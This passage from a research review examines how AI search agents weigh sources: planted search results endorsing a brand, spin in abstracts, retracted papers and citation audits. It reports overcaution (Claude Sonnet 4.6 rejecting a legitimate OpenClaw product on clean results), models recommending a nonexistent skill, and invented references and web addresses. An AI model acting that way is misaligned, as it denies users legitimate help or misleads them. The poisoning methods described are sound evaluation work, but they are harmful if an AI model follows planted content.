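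Two of the other three kinds of cue were versions of text hidden from human visitors to a page, and the third was a search snippet that didn't match the page. These rarely worked. Chen and colleagues think developers have trained models to refuse suspicious instructions but have done less to protect them against false evidence. For example, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the brand in 2.3% of cases when the hidden text contained instructions, and in 18.2% when the same text was presented as a factual report.

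The choice of model mattered more than the subject of the question or the kind of cue. A company's cheaper models tended to be easier to mislead than its more expensive ones, so people who use a free or low-cost assistant may have less protection without knowing it.

Chen and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of planted results. The model endorsed the brand 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two apparently separate sources and 77% with three. The rate stayed about the same when they repeated a single official-looking source two or three times. Placing the planted results at the top, middle or bottom of the list made no significant difference either.

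Gemini 3 Flash did better than the small open models in Schuster and colleagues' study, which changed their answers when the same table appeared twice. Gemini recognized copies and gave them no extra weight. Giving more weight to separate sources is also correct if they are independent, but the model mistook different wording and different kinds of site for signs of independence when one party had produced everything. A seller with a modest budget can create that appearance, and the agent can't easily tell from the search results alone whether the sources are independent.

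Some answers moved towards the planted claim without recommending the brand. Where the sources cited one another, 15% of the answers that didn't endorse the brand still shifted by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking the model to check its own answer wouldn't reliably catch this. In the consumer technology cases where the planting had worked, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on average, while an outside judge that didn't know about the planting rated it at 0.30.

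Prompting models to scrutinize sources, compare them and watch for manipulation reduced endorsements from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Like the hints in Lin and colleagues' benchmark, these instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

The test assumes that the seller has already got a page into the search results, which is often the hardest part, so these percentages don't estimate how often search agents recommend planted brands in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 mini was both the judge and one of the models tested, though its verdicts on a sample fully matched those of Claude Opus 4.7. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier.

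### Rejecting a real product

An agent can easily achieve perfect resistance by never recommending anything unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues tested for this opposite error separately from the 44 questions. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini to recommend add-ons called skills for OpenClaw, a real open-source program for running AI agents. The ten requests covered tasks such as payroll, travel booking and trading.

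| Search results and outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Clean results: rejected OpenClaw or its skills | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Clean results: gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Planted results: recommended a nonexistent skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The two models that had been hardest to mislead on the main questions failed here in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a legitimate product even though nobody had tampered with the results. GPT-5.4 mini answered well until the results were tampered with, and then it gave the user the exact command for installing a skill that didn't exist.

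The way each model resisted planted claims on the main questions may explain this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often remarked that the planted results looked coordinated and then answered from the others. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.4 times per case on average and seems to have relied mostly on what it had learned in training. That would protect it on questions about well-known banks or medicines, but not on questions about a new add-on, which its training wouldn't cover. GPT-5.5 did hardly better in a similar test across three agent programs, accepting 16 of 18 nonexistent skills, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

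Claude's rejections may be specific to OpenClaw. In small checks with clean results, it didn't wrongly reject another agent program or any of eight ordinary developer tools. The rejections also seemed to depend on the stakes. When Chen and colleagues changed four of the requests so that the skill would only read information, such as flight prices, without acting on it, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw, but it still gave a useful answer to only one of the four.

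Whether so much caution is worthwhile depends on how common fakes are and how much harm they do. Suppose 5 of every 100 unfamiliar products an agent finds are fake. An agent that rejected every fake and 80% of the real products would wrongly reject 76 products, while an agent that accepted everything would accept 5 fakes. The cautious agent is the better choice only if accepting a fake does more than about 15 times as much harm as rejecting a real product. A fake skill with access to a company's payroll could easily do that much harm, but a fake wristband probably wouldn't.

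## Can models judge the quality of scientific evidence?

A scientific paper can mislead an agent even when no one has a commercial interest in it. The study may have been too small or badly run, or the researchers may claim more in the abstract than their data support. The journal's name and the date don't reveal these problems, so the agent has to consider the study's methods.

Suppose researchers want to know whether the migraine drug prevents attacks. In a randomized trial, they assign patients to the drug or a placebo by chance, so the two groups should be alike in everything else. In an observational study, they compare patients who happened to take the drug with patients who didn't. These groups may have differed from the start, for example because doctors prescribed the drug mainly for severe migraines. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and combines their results,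 following a plan the reviewers set in advance. The reviewers also grade each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or conduct distorted the result.

A model may find a trial's flaws when a user asks whether the trial is sound, but overlook them when a user asks whether the drug works. Most search agent users ask only about the drug, so they depend on the model to judge the evidence without being asked.

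### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a test called MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each of its 284 questions asks how a medical outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. The model reads the studies that the reviewers used, but not the review itself, and chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

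The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, did worse than V3. Extra medical training helped none of the models that received it and made most of them worse.

Cochrane's reviewers often grade the certainty of their evidence from high to very low, using a system called GRADE. The models agreed with the reviewers less often as the certainty decreased. The models did worst on questions where the correct answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to give a definite answer.

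The standard prompt didn't mention evidence quality, so these results measure how well the models judge it without being asked to. A second prompt told the models to summarize each study's design and participants and to grade the evidence. They still did worse when the evidence was weak.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack skepticism towards weak studies. That is probably part of the explanation, but the models also had less information than the reviewers. The models received the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies and the abstracts of the rest. If an abstract doesn't mention that a third of the patients dropped out, for example, a model given only the abstract can't take that into account.

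DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, read alone, pointed to the review's answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. This result can also be interpreted in more than one way, because a review can correctly reach a conclusion that none of its studies supports alone. Suppose two equally large trials each find that a drug prevents one migraine attack a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 2.2. Both intervals include zero, so neither trial is convincing by itself. Combining them narrows the interval to 0.15 to 1.85, which is good evidence that the drug works. A model could therefore get such questions wrong because it is bad at combining studies, not because it is too trusting.

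DeepSeek V3 also decided which answer each study pointed to. If it misread a study at that stage, it probably misread the study again when it answered the question, which would exaggerate the difference between 92% and 41%.

The reviews date from 2014 to 2024, so the models may have seen some of the conclusions in training. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) uses the same answer categories for 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Its designers warn that even these questions may not be new to a model, because the trials came out before the reviews and an earlier edition of a review may have given the same answer.

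### Abstracts with spin

Researchers call it spin when a paper makes a treatment sound better than its results justify. In one trial of a breast cancer drug, the disease took a median of 5.4 months to progress with treatment A and 3.4 months with treatment B, but the difference was not statistically significant. The original abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, while a neutral version concluded that A "was not more effective".

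This pair comes from a 2014 study in which Boutron and colleagues collected 30 abstracts of cancer trials whose main results were not significant. They rewrote each abstract to remove the spin and replaced the treatments' names with letters. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave both versions to 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for the version with spin.

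| Reader and instructions | Increase in rated benefit |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.71 |
| Models, no mention of spin | 3.38 |
| Models, given their own earlier verdict on whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 |
| Models, given the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| Models, asked to check for spin and then rate the benefit | 1.14 |

Without a warning, all 22 models were more susceptible to spin than the experts. When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even the models that were right more than 80% of the time were swayed more than the experts when they rated the treatments without a warning.

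Rating the version with spin higher isn't always a mistake, because the neutral version sometimes includes results the original left out. In one pair, the original reports that a screening method did better in one group of women, while the neutral version reports no significant difference overall. Someone who reads only the original has better reason to be optimistic. The experts' 0.71 is therefore a fairer standard than zero, and most of the models' ratings were well above it.

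Yun and colleagues repeated the test with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using neutral versions written by GPT-4o. The increase was smaller, at 1.99 points. Giving the models the correct verdict reduced the increase to 1.05 points, but giving them their own verdicts made no difference. Asking them to check for spin first also helped less than it had with the cancer trials.

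The models also passed the spin on in plain-language summaries. All 22 summarized the cancer abstracts, and three of them then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. The ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin. Patients didn't rate the summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how much the spin would mislead them. But a patient who reads only a summary may not see the figures that contradict it.

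Models can also add their own exaggeration. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee in which models' summaries of scientific papers overgeneralized the findings in 26–73% of cases. The models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to overgeneralize.

### Studies that nobody published

An agent could appraise every paper perfectly and still be too optimistic, because researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect. Chauhan calls the resulting distortion the null result gap:

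Δ = P(presented as successful | published) − P(true | published)

A large project replicated only about 36% of 100 psychology studies. If about 92% of published psychology papers present their hypotheses as successful, the gap between reported success and replication is about 56 percentage points. This is a rough estimate, since the 92% is an assumption and a failed replication doesn't prove the original claim false.

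Chauhan argues that searching can widen the gap. A query about a hypothesis tends to resemble the abstracts that support it, while a report of a failed experiment may use different words. For example, many early papers supported ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it, but in 2016 a large replication across many laboratories found little support for it. An agent that found only the early papers would see a consistent body of evidence and have no reason to doubt it.

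Chauhan also estimates that automated research systems could more than double the distortion. The estimate comes from multiplying factors of 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for evaluation. These factors are assumptions based on related research, and nobody measured them in a working system.

### Retracted papers

A journal may withdraw, or retract, a published paper because of error or fraud, but also because of plagiarism or duplicate publication, which don't make the findings false. A retracted paper can still be useful to a historian or to someone studying misconduct. An agent that relies on one should at least mention the retraction.

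*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would flag such problems unprompted. The researchers chose 217 papers that had attracted wide attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had been corrected, carried warnings or were in doubt for other reasons. In September 2024, GPT-4o mini rated each paper's quality 30 times from its title and abstract, without web access.

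None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. 73% of the papers averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading") on the scale used to assess British universities, which runs from one star to four. The researchers also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, so the model could react to a retraction when the text stated it.

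They also asked the model whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true, ten times each. It described the claim as true, partly true or consistent with research in about two-thirds of its answers, and as false in only 1.1%. One claim named the earliest known cheetah species, based on a forged fossil. The journal retracted that paper in 2012. The model was more careful about some health claims, and consistently doubted three about COVID-19.

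The model might have had information about the retractions without mentioning it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) asked three open models without web access directly whether 161 of these papers had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%, even though all the retractions dated from well before the models' training ended. The explanations were often wrong even when the answer was right. The models made only 55 false claims of retraction in about 49,000 usable answers.

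These models seem to lack most of the information, so asking them more directly can't solve the problem. A search agent can look up a paper's status, but audits of tools with web access suggest that many don't check it or don't report what they find.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers, ten of them among the most cited and five retracted shortly before the test. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. The first three requests test whether a tool warns about the retraction unprompted, and the last two questions test what it says when asked.

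| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The last three tools are made for academic research, yet they did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them rely on databases that miss recent retractions. The second column may overstate how well some tools did, since a tool that failed to find a paper would get the same credit as one that left it out on purpose. The scoring was also strict, in that an answer calling a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong if it didn't say that the journal had retracted it.

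Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, made retracted papers easier to find by asking questions such as which study had reached a particular conclusion about stem cells. Each of the 93 questions had a retracted paper as its answer but didn't mention the retraction. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and warned about the retraction in 46 of them. Grok 3 used them 69 times and gave 32 warnings. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, but it invented references in 82 of its answers.

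Whether an AI search tool warns that a paper has been retracted can depend on small details in its data. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, describes informal tests with one famous retracted paper and one obscure one. Ai2 Scholar QA, an academic search tool, mentioned only the famous paper's retraction, perhaps because it relied on comments in other papers. Another tool, Undermind, mentioned only the obscure paper's retraction. Its record of that paper's title included the word "RETRACTED", but its record of the famous paper's title did not.

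Tay also uploaded a copy of the obscure paper with "RETRACTED" stamped across the pages. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized it without a warning, and Tay found that tools often ignored the stamp unless the user asked about a retraction. Many copies have no stamp. A copy saved before the retraction may look sound, and so may a preprint, a version posted before peer review.

### Grading the risk of bias

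Reviewers usually assess a trial's risk of bias by answering detailed questions, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups and whether they reported every outcome they had planned to measure. Reviewers then use the answers to grade the risk for each part of the trial and for the trial as a whole.

Researchers have begun to build tests and tools for this task. *ROBoto2* (2025) presents a dataset and a system in which a language model helps a person grade clinical trials. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a model's judgements are consistent from one level of the assessment to the next. This consistency matters because a model that gives a trial the right overall grade for reasons that don't support it may have done so by chance.

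A model that disagrees with one reviewer isn't necessarily wrong, because human grades are an uncertain standard. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites a study that found low agreement between individual reviewers who used a risk-of-bias tool, and also between pairs who had each agreed on a joint rating.

Thelwall asked the three open models the simpler question of whether a paper contained any clear errors in its research methods, and told them to leave out errors they weren't sure about. The models read the full text of up to 5,000 papers from each of eight journals, in fields from chemistry to the humanities.

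| Model | Share of papers with "clear errors", lowest journal | Highest journal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 58% | 86% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 58% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 100% |

Results depended more on the model than on the journal. Thelwall checked a sample of 30 papers and found that some of the alleged errors didn't exist and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Two papers might have had serious errors but were too complex to judge with confidence.

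Gemma found clear errors in almost every paper, so its verdicts are nearly useless for choosing between them. The same three models had rarely claimed that a sound paper was retracted, so they weren't simply inclined to criticize. The question may have led them to look for errors until they found one. If so, asking a model to be critical won't necessarily make it better at telling strong studies from weak ones.

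Thelwall and colleagues cite earlier research in which ChatGPT's scores for overall quality matched experts' scores better when the model read only the title and abstract than when it read the whole paper. An abstract contains little of what a reviewer needs to judge a study's methods, so the model may have predicted the experts' scores from the topic and the way the authors described their work, without examining the methods closely.

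### Reputation, citations and funding

In Jinadu and colleagues' study, models tended to recommend whichever paper looked more prestigious, but the prompt asked for the paper that best matched a question, not the soundest study.

An author's bad reputation can also affect models' judgments. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports a test by Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers and asked which ones journals had retracted. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, and 50 of his papers that had not been retracted. The rest were by other people named J. Boldt.

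On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of papers by Boldt's namesakes. It is reasonable to be suspicious of Boldt's remaining work, but the chatbots were asked whether a journal had retracted each paper, which anyone can look up. They seem to have partly guessed based on the author instead of checking.

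Developers sometimes ask models to use reputation when judging a paper. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025), a project on detecting papers that should be retracted, prompts models to consider the reputation of the journal, the authors and their institutions as well as the title and abstract. A model that follows this prompt may do well on average but still miss fraud in a leading journal, where more readers are likely to believe it.

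Citations may help a retracted paper reach an agent. Tay had trouble getting three academic tools to retrieve the obscure paper but no trouble with the famous one, which had more than 40 citations. Tay's guess, based on only these two papers, is that the tools rank retracted papers lower and that signs of popularity can cancel this out.

The tests of paid recommendations suggest that models sometimes give a recommendation less weight when the speaker profits from it, but these tests can't show whether models treat industry-funded research sensibly. An industry-funded trial can be larger and better run than an independent one. Researchers could separate the effects of funding and method by giving a model the same abstract with different funding statements, then doing the same with an abstract that describes a weaker design. A good appraiser would take the funding into account but give more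 weight to the design.

### The sources behind Claude's health answers

Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in Claude AI Health Citations*, examined which sources a model chooses when it answers ordinary health questions. In February 2026, they put 3,172 common search-engine questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. After exclusions, 10,038 citations remained.

| Type of source | Share of citations |
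|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 36.5% |
| Government | 31.6% |
| Professional associations and advocacy groups | 28.4% |
| Commercial health sites | 2.2% |
| Encyclopedias and reference works | 0.7% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 0.4% |
| News media | 0.2% |

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, accounted for almost a quarter of all citations, and the ten most cited organizations accounted for 57.8%.

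The study records which sources Claude cites, but doesn't assess whether the research behind them is sound or whether the pages support Claude's answers. A Mayo Clinic page presumably reflects the institution's appraisal of the evidence. Relying on that appraisal is sensible for most patients, but it means the results can't show whether Claude would recognize a weak trial. Only 40 of the 10,038 citations were to journals.

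Readers would often find it hard to check the evidence themselves. Jacques and colleagues examined 542 of the cited pages and found that only 16% of pages from medical institutions listed any references, compared with 35% of commercial pages. Commercial pages were also more likely to say that a medical expert had reviewed them (86% compared with 45%). These signs of quality may have helped the commercial pages get cited, or commercial publishers may just display them more often.

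Jacques and colleagues left out about a third of the links in the original sample because they were broken. They attribute some of Claude's choices to the search engine it uses, but they don't say whether they turned on web search for the test. If it was off, the citations show which institutions Claude associates with health questions, not which pages it would choose from search results.

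## How good are the sources that AI search tools cite?

In most of the experiments so far, models received documents that researchers had chosen, edited or, as in SearchGEO, planted. In an audit, researchers instead put questions to working search tools and check the sources the tools cite. The results are closer to what users get but harder to interpret, because the researchers don't control which pages the search engine finds.

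### How a citation can fail

Suppose a search agent tells a patient that the migraine drug carries a heart warning, and links to a page as evidence. The citation can fail in four ways:

- The address is dead, or the model invented it.
- The page is about something else, such as migraine diets.
- The page is about the drug but doesn't mention a heart warning.
- The page mentions the warning but is a poor source for it, such as an anonymous forum post.

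The agent's claim is true in all four cases, but a bad citation leaves the user without a good way to check it.

### Dead and invented addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025. They counted a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. Depending on the model, 5–18% of addresses were dead and 3–13% appeared to be invented. Some pages counted as invented may have existed, since the archive doesn't save everything.

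Overall, agents that write long research reports invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models that search briefly. Of the two agents tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's agent cited 41 and invented 3.5%. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had once led to real pages, so it probably found them in an outdated search index.

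In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered experts' questions in 32 fields. Overall, 9.4% of Claude's links were dead, compared with 8.5% of GPT's and 4.2% of Gemini's. In health and medicine, 17.4% of Claude's links were dead.

Invented web addresses may be less common in everyday use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that only 1–2% of cited addresses were invented.

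A model can also choose a good source but give a dead link to it. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address the government had shut down months earlier. Dead links are probably the easiest of the four failures to prevent, because a program can test every address before the user sees the answer.

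### Does the page support the claim?

A citation may link to a working page on the right topic that still doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations. A program paired each sentence with its citation and checked whether the link worked. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows the results for eight of the models.

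| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

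Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but a true claim fails this test if the cited page doesn't contain it. The program also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If a link followed three sentences but supported only the last, the first two could count as failures.

Some of the unsupported claims probably came from other pages the model had found. Amani and colleagues checked claims against all the search results an agent had received. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims were supported only by pages the answer didn't cite. Another 15–20% or more had no support in any result. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. Lack of support anywhere in the search results is therefore a stronger sign that a claim is false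 than a missing or wrong citation, which is only a weak sign.

To test whether more searching helps, Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (such as searches) that two models could make. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
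| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every depth, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic, so a user who clicked a few links to check them would not have noticed the decline.

The researchers think that the models were overloaded and mixed up facts from different pages. But the reports may also have changed. After two searches a model may make a few general claims, and after a hundred it may make many specific ones, which are harder to support. If longer reports had more uncited sentences between links, the program's pairing rule would also have lowered their scores. Judging from the published percentages, some of these figures seem to come from only a few dozen citations, so the general decline is better evidence than any single number.

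Short answers may have fewer unsupported claims. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports on an analysis of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. About one claim in nine in these summaries had no support in the cited source.

### Scoring the cited pages

These tests treat a blog and a government report as equally good if both contain the claim. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead grades the pages themselves. It put 100 questions to eight language models, Google Search and three search tools built for AI systems (Exa, Tavily and Gensee). The questions covered shopping, fact-checking, debates, research that combines several facts, and queries from the forum Quora. This produced 3,996 sources, including the top five Google results for each question.

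An LLM judge scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Three concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity. The other five are freshness, transparency about the site's owner, accountability of the author, authority of the site, and clarity of layout. The overall score is out of 100 and gives each content criterion 1.5 times the weight of each of the other five.

| System | Relevance | Accuracy | Freshness | Site authority | Overall |
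|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 83.4 |
| Gensee | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 81.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 81.3 |
| Exa | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 80.1 |
| Google Search | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 79.0 |
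| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 78.3 |
| Tavily | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 78.3 |

GPT-5 had clearly the highest score, though the pages it cited were less relevant than those of several other systems. Ten of the twelve systems scored within four points of one another, and Google's ordinary results were in the middle of that group. The AI systems therefore didn't reliably cite better pages than a user would find at the top of Google.

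To check the judge, two graduate students graded 45 of the pages. On average, the judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.37 to 0.56 points for seven of the criteria and by 0.91 for freshness. That 0.91 is larger than the freshness gap between any two systems. The researchers also used these 45 pages to choose the examples in the judge's instructions, so the judge may do worse on new pages.

The accuracy score partly measures how a page looks, because under the scoring instructions claims that cite primary sources get 5, while plausible claims without links get only 3, even if they are true. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes Gensee, the tool that came third.

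Jin and colleagues argue that the best sources are far down in search results, because GPT-5's sources overlapped least with Google's results and Tavily's overlapped most. The systems in between don't fit this pattern well. Only 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's sources were in Google's first five pages, compared with 37% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but Claude scored higher.

### The right kind of source for the subject

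SourceBench scores a page's authority and ownership in the same way whatever the subject, but a programming forum can be an excellent source on code, and a forum post about drug doses may be dangerous. Seo and colleagues therefore score each type of source separately for ten subjects. These are five of them:

| Subject | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
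|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Shopping and travel | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A citation counts as unsuitable if it scores 1 or 2. For each subject, ten specialists or researchers rated the same combinations, and every score in the table was less than two points from their consensus.

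In March and April 2026, the researchers asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums. They could evaluate 761,495 of the resulting citations. Of these, 27.1% were unsuitable, 30.6% didn't support the answer's claim, and 5.1% had a purpose that clashed with the question, such as a sales page cited for a plain fact. Only 0.42% failed all three tests, the share expected by chance if the failures were unrelated.

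GPT-5 had few unsuitable sources (8.0%) but many unsupported claims (42.3%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 had more unsuitable sources (30.1%) and fewer unsupported claims (12.3%). GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official bodies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 took 31.8% from blogs and social media. This fits GPT-5's high score in SourceBench, which grades the cited pages but not whether the answer agrees with them.

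The gap in support may be partly due to how Seo and colleagues extracted the claims. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation, which could include a sentence the link wasn't meant to support. For Anthropic and Google, they used the passage that the company's system returned with the citation. Onweller and colleagues used the same program for every model, and the companies' results overlapped. Pages supported 52–77% of the claims from Anthropic's models and 39–59% of those from OpenAI's.

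In medicine, law and finance, 38.3% of citations were unsuitable, compared with 21.1% in other subjects. Some of this difference comes from the scoring table, in which half the types of source count as unsuitable for medicine but none do for shopping or everyday life. A model that cited the same mix of sources in every subject would therefore have more unsuitable citations in medicine.

The table can also reject the best source for a particular user. For the journalist checking what the drug maker announced at launch, that source is the company's press release, but it would score 2 as a company page about medicine. It would probably also fail the test of purpose, because it promotes a product and the journalist's question is factual.

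Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of answers had at least one citation that failed. This figure depends heavily on the number of citations, since each one is another chance to fail. An answer with eight good sources and one weak blog isn't necessarily misleading.

The answers with the most citations had fewer unsupported claims than those with the fewest (28% compared with 34%) but more unsuitable sources (32% compared with 22%). These figures mix different models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both cited many sources (12.7 per answer) and had few unsupported claims. The figures therefore don't show what would happen if one model searched more, and they don't necessarily contradict Onweller and colleagues' finding that more searching reduces support for claims.

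### Do AI search tools cite popular sites?

Two large studies seem to disagree about whether AI systems favor popular websites. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found that AI search tools tend to cite less popular sites than ordinary search engines return. Amani and colleagues found that agents prefer more popular sites. Both studies measured popularity with Tranco, a list that ranks websites mainly by traffic.

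Zhang and colleagues entered 55,936 queries from the summer of 2025 into six AI tools (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Google's AI Mode, Grok and Perplexity) and into Google and Bing. The AI tools cited an average of 4.3 web addresses per answer, while the first page of Google and Bing results had an average of 10.3. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited nothing in 38%. Of all the websites in the study, 37% appeared only in the AI tools' answers.

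The median site that Google returned ranked 746th on the Tranco list. ChatGPT's median was similar, at 713th, but the other five tools' medians ranged from 1,362nd (Perplexity) to 3,912th (Copilot). Bing's median was 2,412th, so three of the six tools cited more popular sites than Bing did on this measure.

Amani and colleagues compared the cited sites with the results that each agent's search tool returned. These results already differed from Google's, since agents write their own queries and each company uses its own search engine. For example, Reddit and YouTube dominated ChatGPT's and Grok's results but never appeared in Claude's. The agents then cited the more popular sites among their results.

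Both findings can therefore be true. Suppose the sites on Google's first page have a median rank of 700. An agent's search tool returns sites ranked 1,000, 2,000, 9,000, 30,000 and 80,000, and the agent cites the first two. Their median rank is 1,500, so they are more popular than the results the agent received (median 9,000) but less popular than those on Google's first page. The studies also cover different periods, and only ChatGPT and Grok appear in both.

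Traffic, like the link counts in AuthorityBench, doesn't show that a site is reliable, although Amani and colleagues describe the high-traffic sites as more authoritative. Zhang and colleagues checked reliability separately with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and found that the AI tools did no better overall than the ordinary search engines. Wikipedia made up about a third of the rated citations, and the researchers gave it a score slightly below the midpoint of their scale. Gemini had the lowest credibility scores, but 41% of its rated citations were to Wikipedia, so its result depends heavily on whether Wikipedia's score is fair.

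### Answers about the news

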